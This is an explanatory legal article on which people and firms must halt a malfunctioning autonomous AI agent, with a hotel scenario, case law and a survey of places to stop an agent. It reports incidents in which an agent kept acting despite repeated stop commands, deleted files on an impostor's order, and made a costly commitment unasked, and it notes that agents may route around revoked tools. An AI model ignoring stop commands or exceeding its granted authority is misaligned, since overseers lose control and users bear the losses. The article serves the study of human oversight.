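# Who must halt an autonomous AI process: human supervisory duties and liability

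## What halting an AI process involves

An autonomous AI process is a running AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each step. Halting one means stopping some or all of its actions, temporarily or permanently. Agents run most of these processes. An agent consists of an AI model, which produces text and instructions, and a program that carries out those instructions through tools, accounts and services.

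Suppose a hotel company uses an AI agent to keep its linen in stock. At 11 p.m. the agent orders 4,000 towels when the hotel needs 400. The agent's program cannot read the format of the wholesaler's confirmation, so it records the order as failed and the model places it again. This repeats every twenty minutes. By 6 a.m. the wholesaler has received more than twenty orders and charged the hotel for several of them. Who should have stopped the agent?

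Smaller errors of this sort have already happened. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini model in charge of a café in Stockholm, and the agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny shop. It also placed ten separate orders with one supplier within 48 hours, incurring $106 in delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A member of Andon Labs' staff attributed the trouble to the model's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The record of earlier orders had dropped out of that window, so the agent could not check new orders against it. The sums were trivial and the café was an experiment, but the baristas had to deal with the deliveries even though they had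 not set up the agent or trained its model.

### The people and firms around an agent

In the hotel's case, the user is the purchasing manager, who gave the agent its task and went to bed. The deployer is the hotel company, which used the agent for its own purposes. The developer is the firm that trained the model, which is seldom the firm that sells the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the thirty widely used agents it catalogued depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A host is a firm whose servers run the model or the agent's program, and the two often have different hosts. A public authority is a regulator, minister or court with the power to order any of the others to stop, though it usually has to rely on them to carry out the order.

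One firm may fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent and also runs the program around it. But on the business platform HubSpot, customers configure agents that use HubSpot's program and OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

With so many parties involved, each can easily blame the others. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the firm operating the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to make them,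 and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. In the worst case, the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase. All four measures have to be taken before the ticket is bought, whereas the towel orders continue for seven hours, during which people could still limit the loss.

### Duty, authority and ability

Whether anyone halts an AI process depends on duty, authority and ability, which people often conflate. A duty to halt is a legal obligation to stop the process when stated conditions are met. Authority to halt is permission to stop it, by law, contract or office, whether or not one is obliged to. Ability to halt is having the technical means, information and time to stop it. Anyone beside an escalator has both the authority and the ability to stop it, since anyone may press the red button and can reach it, but with an AI agent a person can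 have one without the other.

The purchasing manager owns the task and may cancel it whenever she likes. If she wakes at two in the morning with only her phone, and the program does not act on a typed "stop", she has the authority to halt it but not the ability.

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had trouble stopping an AI agent in February 2026. She had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her inbox and told it to ask before acting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that this instruction was lost during context compaction, which shortens a long record to fit the model's context window, and that the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue's posts in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* show that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to kill its processes. Accounts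 differ on the damage. The database records that the agent attempted to delete emails, while Yue's message to the agent refers to deletions under way.

An engineer at the hosting firm may, by contrast, have the ability to halt the process but not the authority. He has noticed the burst of identical orders and could shut down the server in a minute, but the hosting contract lets him suspend a customer only for unpaid bills or attacks on others. Ability without authority can also be dangerous. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges.

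Suppose the hotel's night receptionist has a login, and company rules allow any employee to pause the agent. She has the authority and the ability to stop it, but nobody has assigned her to watch it, and nothing so far suggests that she has a duty to. A security firm has signed a contract to monitor the agent overnight and stop it if it goes wrong, so the firm has a duty. But the hotel never sent the firm a password, so its staff can't stop the agent, and they have no authority to do so because the finance director never signed the form that would let them use the purchasing account.

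Perez offers some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, about 80 percent involved no stop. Where somebody could have provided for a stop but none occurred, legal authority was mostly what was missing for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, while technical capacity was mostly what was missing for vehicles, robots and agents. These proportions are rough because they rest on language models' judgements about stops that never happened. If the pattern is right, though, giving the hotel's purchasing manager more authority will help little, and she needs a control that works from her phone.

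### Why there is rarely one switch

The term "kill switch", often used in public debate for the control that halts an AI process, refers in bills to a range of measures rather than a single device. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US proposal of July 2026, would have a company disable or throttle a number of technical processes and involves no physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible switches at many levels, from hardware to communications networks. Each level has its own "intervention owner", the party with technical control, who need not be the developer or owner of the technology. Each level also offers narrow and blunt options, such as disconnecting a single chip or a whole data centre.

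An AI agent consists of a model and a conventional program that carries out the model's requests. When a model is asked to send an email, Perez points out, it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. A model's output therefore cannot by itself defeat a halt. If the model outputs a refusal to shut down, that text has an effect only if the program executes it. Whatever the model outputs, people can revoke the program's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access), close its accounts or cut its connection. The drawback is that both the model and the program have to be stopped, since stopping one leaves the other in working order.

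Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. They found none for four others, all of which run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. They read public documentation and did not test the controls, so undocumented stop buttons may exist, but a manager would have trouble finding one in an emergency. The effect of a stop button also depends on where in the system it acts.

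### Six places to stop a running agent

Perez distinguishes six places to intervene. He presents them as a sketch, not in the order they would be used, and concedes that the list is incomplete. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents under test communicated through a shared store of software components, which would have been a seventh place to intervene.

The developer usually controls the model's output and can stop the model from generating anything further, including new towel orders. An instruction that the model has already passed to the program may still go through, so the wholesaler may receive one more order after the halt.

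**Tool interfaces** are the connections through which the program acts on other systems, here the wholesaler's ordering site and the hotel's payment account. The deployer usually controls them and can withdraw access to one without affecting the rest, which makes them the natural place for a limited halt. The agent could be stopped from buying, for example, but still count towels. However, the program may retry, switch to another tool or find another route, such as emailing an order to a second wholesaler. Commercial products are meant to close such gaps. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes one of them, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft's assurance that the halt holds even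 against evasion can apply only to credentials that the product manages.

Either the deployer or a cloud firm controls **the server the program runs on**. Shutting it down ends the loop that kept placing the orders, as Yue did when she reached her computer. The model remains available to its other users, and a person or an automatic restart can bring the program back on another machine. The agent may also have started other agents to handle parts of its task. Shavit and colleagues argue that the original user should be able to shut all of those down too, because they would otherwise keep running after the first agent stops.

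The developer typically controls **the model's servers** too. If these servers stop responding, the hotel's program receives no new instructions, and neither does any other customer's program that relied on them. The hotel's program keeps running, and its earlier calls to the wholesaler have already gone out. It may not be cut off for long, because somebody could connect it to another model. Nine of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let the user choose among models from different companies.

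The model's servers use specialised processors, over which a chip maker or a regulator might have some control, though at present that control is slight. Export rules govern who may acquire such chips, but not their operation afterwards. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only while they hold a periodically renewed licence. Somebody would then have to act to keep the chips running, rather than to stop them. Halting the chips would stop the model, but the hotel's program would keep running if, as is common, it is on another firm's ordinary server.

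A utility or the data centre's operator can cut the electricity. This stops everything running on the affected equipment, including the work of unrelated customers, but does not stop any part of the agent housed elsewhere. It may also destroy or corrupt the logs an investigator would use to work out what the agent did and who could have stopped it.

The least disruptive way to halt the hotel's agent is probably to revoke its access to ordering and payment and then shut down its program. Someone has to know this, be able to reach whoever controls the access and the program, and check afterwards that the orders have stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues list much the same requirements for officials who may one day order such a halt: finding where the incident originates, choosing the least disruptive mechanism that will end it, identifying the owner, and verifying the result.

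### What a halt leaves behind

Halting the agent at any of the six places does not undo what it has already done. The messages have gone out, the payments have left the account, and even the hotel's own stock database still shows towels that the hotel does not want. Stopping halfway through a task can also create a new problem. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that stops after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting. They suggest that an agent should prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the meeting may not take place. The aim is a safe state, in which the stopped process and everything depending on it cause no further harm. Reaching that state takes more than switching the agent off, because someone at the hotel still has to ring the wholesaler before the lorries leave.

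If the lorries do leave and cause a loss, a court may order compensation (civil liability) or impose a punishment (criminal liability). Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Under strict liability, a person or firm is liable for harm however careful they were, but the injured party must still prove what caused the harm and, in most product cases, that the product was defective.

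An omission is a failure to act. A person can be liable for an omission only if they had a duty to act, for example because of a contract or because they created the danger. Omission and negligence can overlap. An employee whose job was to watch the orders but who fell asleep may be liable for a negligent omission. The receptionist who saw the orders scroll past all night and did nothing is a harder case, because a court would first have to find that she had a duty to stop them.

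## Finding who already has a legal duty to act

The law's default rule favors the receptionist. The common law, the largely judge-made law of England, the United States and most other English-speaking countries, does not generally require people to protect others from harm they did not cause. A strong swimmer who sees a stranger drowning and walks on is not liable to the stranger's family. But courts have made exceptions, and who must halt an AI process depends largely on who falls under one of them.

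Most of the exceptions developed in cases of injury or property damage. Courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial loss, such as the cost of unwanted towels, unless a contract covers it. So suppose the hotel's agent also runs the laundry at night. It starts a dryer, cannot read the machine's signal that the cycle has finished, records the cycle as failed and starts it again. By 4 a.m. the towels have caught fire and the fire has spread to the bakery next door, whose owner has no contract with anyone involved.

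### No general duty to prevent harm

The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) shows how far the rule protects people who fail to act. In March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled his car into a ditch. He recognised the danger to others, so he waved at passing traffic and rang the police. Officers put out a "police slow" sign, swept up the debris, then took the sign away and left. About twenty minutes later, another car skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers. A disciplinary tribunal found the officers guilty of misconduct, one of them of gross misconduct. Tindall's widow still lost her claim for compensation, because the officers had not made the road more dangerous than they found it.

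The judges distinguish between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit, which they find clearer than distinguishing between "acts" and "omissions". Two older cases they discuss show the difference. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a river authority took 178 days to mend a sea wall that competent workers could have mended in 14. It owed the flooded landowner nothing, since his land would have stayed under water just as long if the authority had never come. In a 1997 case from Hampshire, the fire authority had to pay after firefighters turned off a working sprinkler system and the building burned down.

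In the laundry, a passer-by who switches off one dryer but overlooks the other resembles the river authority. One who silences the smoke alarm because the noise annoys him resembles the firefighters. This discourages people from stepping in, because a person risks no liability by leaving a runaway agent alone but may be liable if trying to stop it does new damage, for instance by shutting down a program that also runs the ventilation.

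### How a duty arises

The clearest way to acquire a legal duty to deal with a danger is to create it. Miller, a vagrant sleeping in an empty house, fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress on fire. He told the police that he had nothing to put it out with, so he moved to the next room and went back to sleep. In March 1983, the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, upheld his conviction for arson in *Regina v Miller*. He had dropped the cigarette by accident, but he committed the crime after waking, when he failed to take what Lord Diplock called "measures that lie within one's power to counteract a danger" of his own making. He did not have to fight the fire himself, as he could have called the fire brigade. His duty began only when he woke and realised what he had done.

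American civil law has a similar rule in section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a non-binding summary of the law on civil wrongs that US courts often follow. Anyone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the conduct was blameless. Somebody who starts an agent therefore cannot escape the duty by showing that the task was sensible. The duty covers only harm of a type characteristic of the conduct, and people may dispute which harms are characteristic of agents because courts have had little practice deciding this.

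People can also have a duty because they control a danger they did not create. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tall gum tree on an Australian farm. The farmer felled the tree and left it to burn itself out, but the wind rose and the fire reached his neighbours. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held him liable because the fire was on his land and he could have put it out with water. What such a person must do depends on their physical ability and money, so the court would have expected less of a frail or poor farmer.

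39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024), which discusses *Tindall*, lists special control over a source of danger as an exception to the rule on omissions. Another exception is assuming responsibility for protecting someone, usually by contract but sometimes just by behaving so that others rely on it. If a security firm contracts with the hotel to watch its agent, the firm owes the hotel that service, but a third party such as the baker has to show that the duty extends to him. Section 43 of the Restatement extends the duty in certain cases, such as when the firm has taken over a duty that the hotel owed to its neighbours.

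A person who prevents others from helping may acquire a duty too. Mrs Tindall argued that Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if the police had not arrived. The Supreme Court accepted the principle, but the officers had no reason to know that he had been warning drivers. The principle could also apply to an employee who writes "I'm dealing with it" in the hotel's group chat and then goes to bed. She knows that her colleagues, who might have stopped the dryers, are leaving them alone because of her message.

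The last ground for a duty to act is being in charge of somebody dangerous. In September 1962, three officers took a party of young offenders from a borstal, a kind of youth prison, to work on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. Seven of the boys escaped at night while, according to the legal scholar Ernest Weinrib, their supervisors slept. The boys set one yacht adrift and it collided with another, whose owners sued the government. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords decided only the preliminary question of whether the officers could owe the owners a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming them. The judges held by four to one that they could, because the officers had power over the boys, and boys trying to get off an island will obviously look for a boat. Lord Diplock would have limited the duty to owners of property near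 the place of escape, which would exclude people a fugitive might rob weeks later in another town.

Section 41 of the Restatement lists American relationships of this kind: parent and dependent child, custodian and person in custody, mental-health professional and patient, and employer and employee when the job helps the employee to do harm. In each, one party is in charge of another person. A court could extend the reasoning to an AI agent, but it may not need to, because an agent is legally a thing that somebody runs. Its operator is therefore in much the same position as the farmer with the burning tree.

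### Guarantors in German law

German lawyers use one term, guarantor, for a person who has a duty to act on any of these grounds. Under section 13 of the Criminal Code, a person who fails to avert a harm is punishable only if they were legally responsible for ensuring that it did not happen, and if the failure is equivalent to causing the harm by action. The section doesn't list the guarantors, so courts and scholars have had to work out who they are. Some guarantors, such as parents and lifeguards, must protect particular people against dangers of every sort. Others, such as dog keepers and machine operators, must keep one source of danger from hurting anyone.

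The distinction determines what a supervisor's job covers. Someone the hotel hires to protect its guests from fire must act whether the agent or a dropped cigarette started it, but has no duty to protect the bakery. Someone responsible for the agent can ignore the cigarette, but must protect the guests, the baker and anyone else the agent could harm. If a job description only requires an employee to "oversee" the system, it is unclear which of these duties the employee has.

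German courts are generally stricter than English or American ones about when prior conduct creates a duty to act. They usually require that the conduct that created the danger was itself a breach of duty, whereas in England Miller's accident was enough. In Germany, a manager who sets up an agent with proper care does not become a guarantor merely because it later goes wrong, though she may still be one because she controls the agent. Who is running the process when it goes wrong therefore probably matters more there than who started it.

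A post inside a company can also create the duty. In 2009, the German Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of the head of internal audit at Berlin's street-cleaning company, who knew that the company was overcharging property owners and did nothing. His duty protected the company's customers, even though his contract was with the company. The court remarked that compliance officers, whose job is to prevent breaches of the law within a firm, would regularly be guarantors against crimes connected with the firm's business. By that reasoning, a company that appoints somebody to watch its AI agents may be making them a guarantor, even if neither the company nor that person realises it.

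### Liability for failing to supervise

So far each person has answered for their own failure. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that in English law nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because AI is not a legal person. The hotel is therefore vicariously liable if a night manager carelessly ignores the dryer's alarm, but not if no employee was careless. American courts might go further. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) says the doctrine could "plausibly be extended" to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

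Some organisations owe duties that they cannot pass on to anyone else. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that if an NHS trust uses another firm's diagnostic tool and the tool harms a patient, the trust may be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. It must then try to recover the money from the tool's developer. An employer's duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work is similar, so a laundry worker injured in the fire would have an easier claim than the baker.

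Germany punishes poor supervision directly. Section 130 of its Administrative Offences Act applies to a business owner who, intentionally or negligently, fails to take the supervisory measures needed to prevent breaches of the business's legal duties. The owner is liable only if a breach occurs that is punishable by a criminal penalty or a fine, and proper supervision could have prevented it or made it considerably harder. Required measures include choosing supervisors carefully and supervising them. If the breach is a crime, the individual can be fined up to one million euros and the company up to ten million.

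The section only partly fits the hotel case. Ordering too many towels breaks no law, so nobody commits the offence by letting the orders continue. If the agent had emailed guests' passport details to strangers, a legal duty would be involved. Even then, the section applies only if a person in the business committed a breach, and an agent is not a person. A prosecutor would probably look for an employee who had ignored a warning.

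United States law goes furthest in holding a company's top executives liable. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats and mice in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year, and wrote to Park about Baltimore. When they returned to Baltimore in March 1972, conditions had improved but there were still rodents. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said the company's lawyer had told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. Park also said he could not think of anything more useful he could have done. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

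In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to show that he had taken part in the violation or intended it. An officer can defend himself by producing evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. Delegating the job to a subordinate, as Park had done, does not make an officer powerless.

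The doctrine applies in food and drug law and a few similar fields of public protection, so it would not cover a laundry fire. It could apply to a food company whose agent kept raising the temperature of a cold store. Pleading that no one on the night shift could stop the agent might not protect the company's president, because the offence includes failing to prevent a violation, and a president who could have refused to install an agent without a working stop control had some power over the outcome. The plea seems more promising for the night-shift manager, because head office chose the agent.

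### Who had to stop the dryers

Few courts have yet decided cases about harm from AI. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the fullest attempt to predict how English courts will decide them. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concludes that existing law can generally deal with harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind any court, and it does not cover public authorities' use of AI.

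The purchasing manager, who started the agent, is the first candidate. Because she created the danger, she could have a duty of the kind in *Miller* or section 39, but in *Miller*, the English criminal case, the duty began when the defendant woke. While she sleeps, she can be faulted only for her earlier carelessness in leaving the agent alone with two dryers. Once an alert wakes her at two, she must do whatever is in her power. If she types "stop" and it has no effect, she is still not excused if she could ring the front desk and have somebody pull out the plug.

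The hotel company is the easiest to hold to a duty. It chose the agent, owns the dryers and controls the building, and its duty continues while its staff sleep. Lavy and colleagues think that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and a firm that lets hot machinery run unwatched all night would struggle to argue that a fire was unforeseeable. If the hotel sues the agent's seller over the towels, a court may also reduce its damages for its own share of the fault, including its failure to act. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes one of the statement's examples of such fault, a user "failing to intervene when errors first emerged".

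The hotel bought its agent from the firm that built the program that misread the dryer. In the statement's terms, that firm is an application developer. The closest example in the statement is a firm that supplies software for reading medical scans. According to A&O Shearman, Lavy and colleagues suggest that such a firm may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The firm that sold the hotel its agent is in a similar position if it knew that the program sometimes mistakes success for failure.

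Lavy and colleagues consider a seller more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. They rely on *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively maintained a cryptocurrency's software owed duties to the currency's owners. A&O Shearman acknowledge that this creates a perverse incentive, because a firm might avoid the duty by never fixing anything. They doubt that many firms would do this, since neglecting known faults makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely.

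It is harder to show that the model's developer had a duty to act. A general-purpose model can run a laundry or draft a will, and Lavy and colleagues think its developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough. They consider it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. They expect such cases to be rare, and compare the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, since misuse of a model can do far more damage than misuse of a knife. Neither argument helps the baker much, because nobody misused anything. He would do better to argue that the developer learned of the fault and could have acted. Product-safety law has its own rules on that, and in some countries a maker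 that fails to recall a dangerous product commits a crime.

Neither the baker nor the hotel can count on the host having a duty to stop the agent. Its engineer can stop the agent, but *Tindall* and *East Suffolk* both show that power to prevent harm does not by itself create a duty to use it. The baker could argue that the host has special control over the source of the danger. The host would reply that it controls a server while the hotel controls the dryers, and that a landlord is similarly not liable for everything a tenant does with the electricity. The host probably has the stronger argument, unless it has promised to monitor what its customers run. Whittaker includes hosting suppliers among the participants in the supply chain, and the statement predicts that contracts will settle most questions of liability between participants. The hotel's hosting contract gives the engineer no duty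 to help and, because it allows suspension only on narrow grounds, arguably forbids him to do so.

The security firm never received its password, so it cannot be at fault for failing to press a button it could not reach. It could still have telephoned, and it should have complained about the missing password before its first night. Its legal position is worse if the hotel sent its own night watchman home because the firm was on duty, since the laundry is then less safe than if the firm had never signed the contract.

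A bystander, such as a hotel guest who sees the laundry's dryers start again at three, has no duty to act under English law. In Germany, section 323c of the Criminal Code requires anyone to give necessary and reasonable help in an accident or a common danger, on pain of up to a year in prison, so once there is a fire the guest must at least raise the alarm. British employees, including the hotel's receptionist, must by law take reasonable care for the safety of people whom their acts or omissions at work may affect. She would probably have to do something about a smoking dryer, but the duty would not extend to the 4,000 towels unless they put someone's safety at risk.

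The law most readily places a duty on the hotel, whose staff are asleep, and least readily on the engineer, who is awake and within reach of the switch. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no one in an AI supply chain can see all of it. Here, the engineer sees the repeated commands and the guest sees the dryers, but neither sees both.

### Whether an AI's "choice" breaks the chain

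Any of these parties might say that the agent itself decided to restart the dryers. When one person creates a risk and another then freely chooses to do harm, courts often treat the later choice as the cause and release the first person from liability. This is why a knife manufacturer is not liable for stabbings. The parties could argue that an agent that picks its own steps is likewise the cause of the harm, rather than its user.

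Lavy and colleagues regard an AI's autonomous acts as closer in substance to human decisions than to the workings of a tool, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). But an AI, unlike a criminal, cannot be sued or sent to prison, so releasing the people behind it from liability could leave nobody responsible. Lavy and colleagues conclude that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on how closely somebody was supervising the AI, or should have been. Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that they also compare an autonomous AI to a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as releasing the adult who carelessly gave the child the chance.

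Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to the fault of others. The statute removes a defense but does not create a duty, so a Californian host that had no duty to watch the hotel's agent does not gain one from it.

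Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the view of some scholars that unpredictable software strains the ordinary law of causation. He notes that doctors often cannot say whether a treatment would have saved a particular patient, yet courts have found ways to decide malpractice cases. The UK statement, as reported by A&O Shearman, is more cautious and accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops.

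Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, offers a more careful version of the objection, in which the agent's choice shifts responsibility from the user to the firms behind the agent. Yao's leading example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he set the goal and the agent chose the means. On this view, responsibility should fall on whoever let the agent make large commitments without confirmation. If an agent pursues a goal nobody gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable, borrowing the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee on a "frolic" of his own.

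This is a sensible way to divide the cost of a commitment that the agent has already made, but a weaker guide to who must halt an agent that is still running. The contractor and frolic rules release people from liability for somebody else's wrong, but they do not remove any duty to deal with a danger that those people created or control. If the man in Yao's example had woken to find the agent still negotiating, the contractor analogy would not have explained why he could let it continue. The frolic rule is even less relevant in England, because nobody there is vicariously liable for an AI.

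*Dorset Yacht* answers the objection most directly. The boys were human beings who chose to take a boat, but their choice did not rule out a duty on the officers, whose job was to prevent such choices. By the same reasoning, a supervisor whose task is to stop an agent that goes wrong is not released from her duty when it does.

The remaining objection is about foreseeability, which depends on how generally the failure is described. Hardly anyone could have predicted that this program would misread this dryer's signal, but agents often repeat an action because they have lost track of having done it, as with the ten orders from the Stockholm café. Yao cites the view that a general class of failure can be foreseeable even when the particular failure is not, though he thinks this establishes only that somebody had a duty, not how to divide the blame. For a duty to halt, foreseeability also becomes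 less of a problem as the night goes on, because a manager who has read three alerts about the same dryer can foresee a fourth, even if the first restart was a surprise.

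## Finding what the maker owes after release

Suppose that a week before the laundry fire, three other hotels told the agent's seller that their dryers kept restarting. The hotel's staff decide when their agent runs, but product-safety law can still require the maker of a dangerous product to deal with copies it has already sold. The maker may have to monitor (collect and study reports of trouble), warn users, correct the fault, withdraw the product (stop it reaching more customers) or recall it (get it back from those who have it). None of these is quite a duty to halt, since even a recalled dryer can keep running until its owner acts on the notice.

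### Warning in America, recalling in Europe

The Restatement volume on product liability, published in 1998, treats warnings and recalls very differently. Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. This requires four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people to warn and assume they are unaware of the risk, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. The firm that sold the agent probably meets all four, since it has a list of customers and could email them a warning to switch off laundry control at night.

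Under section 11, the same seller is liable for failing to recall only if a government directive specifically requires a recall, or if the seller carries out a voluntary recall carelessly. The drafters feared that improving a product would become ruinously expensive if every safety improvement obliged the maker to recall its older models. They also thought government agencies were better than courts at gathering the data needed. Agencies have recall powers over cars, medicines and many household goods, but Perez notes that Congress has enacted no general regime for stopping AI systems. An American seller that sends a clear warning can therefore probably leave the agent running.

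Whether the seller had reason to warn depends on what it knew or should have known, which gives it a motive not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The "should know" test is meant to cover a firm that avoids finding out, but an outsider may struggle to show what the firm would have found. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

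In the European Union, the maker of a dangerous consumer product must act without waiting for an order. The General Product Safety Regulation replaced an older directive in December 2024, according to a client note from the law firm SZA (2024). A manufacturer with reason to believe that a product it has sold is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, and tell consumers and the authorities. It must also investigate complaints, and its recall notice must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". However, the regulation covers only products that consumers buy or are likely to use, so it probably doesn't cover an AI agent sold to hotels. Whether it covers software sold on its own is less settled.

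The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to halt, because its definition of a recall includes disabling a system. A provider, the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules. Those duties do not yet apply, and a laundry agent might not count as high-risk.

### The leather spray case

In Germany, failing to recall a product can be a crime. The leading case, the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990) of the Bundesgerichtshof, the Federal Court of Justice, concerned a spray for waterproofing and treating shoes and other leather goods. From late autumn 1980, the manufacturer received reports that customers had developed breathing trouble, coughs, nausea, chills and fever after using the spray. Doctors usually found fluid in their lungs. Many went to hospital and some into intensive care, though most recovered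 quickly with treatment.

The firm did look for the cause. It had increased the silicone oil in one spray in mid-1980, so it reversed the change and later removed the silicone. It also went back to its previous supplier of another ingredient. The reports continued and spread to its second brand. In mid-April 1981 it stopped making and selling certain sprays, but resumed within days because its own laboratory had found nothing.

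On 12 May 1981, the four managing directors held a special meeting to discuss only the injuries. The chief chemist told them that there was no indication so far that the sprays were toxic and no reason for a recall. He proposed outside tests and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider halting sales, recalling the cans or issuing a public warning only if the tests revealed a "genuine product fault" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of two sales subsidiaries heard about the decision afterwards and adopted it. More customers fell ill, and the firm did not begin a recall until 20 September 1983, after the federal health office and a ministry had intervened. By the time of the judgment, nobody had identified the harmful substance.

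A regional court in Mainz convicted the chemist, both subsidiary heads and two of the four directors. A third director had died, and the court had separated the case against the fourth. Of the 42 injuries covered by the convictions, ten came from cans made or sold after the meeting, and the judges treated these as harm caused by action. The other 32 came from cans already on their way to customers when the defendants should have acted, so the offence was an omission. The two directors received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months and one subsidiary head received a suspended sentence of a year. All three were also fined. The other subsidiary head and the chemist received only fines. On appeal, the Federal Court upheld the convictions of the four managers and acquitted the chemist.

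The managers argued that nobody knew what was wrong with the spray. The judges replied that ruling out every other cause was enough, even without an explanation of how the spray did the damage. They also held that the directors could not wait for the laboratory to find out. By the same reasoning, the agent's seller could not leave the dryers running while its engineers worked out why the agent restarted them.

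The judges also rejected legal scholar Bernd Schünemann's view that a maker's duty ends when the goods leave its control. They pointed out that injury reports collect at the manufacturer, and that dealers and customers are most likely to heed a recall from the firm that knows the product. The duty depends on whether the firm can in fact influence what happens to the goods, even if it has no legal right to take them back. Selling a product that endangers people in normal use was wrongful enough to make the firm's managers guarantors, with a duty to act, even if the firm had not been careless when it sold the cans. A maker that took every care can therefore still acquire the duty when injury reports arrive.

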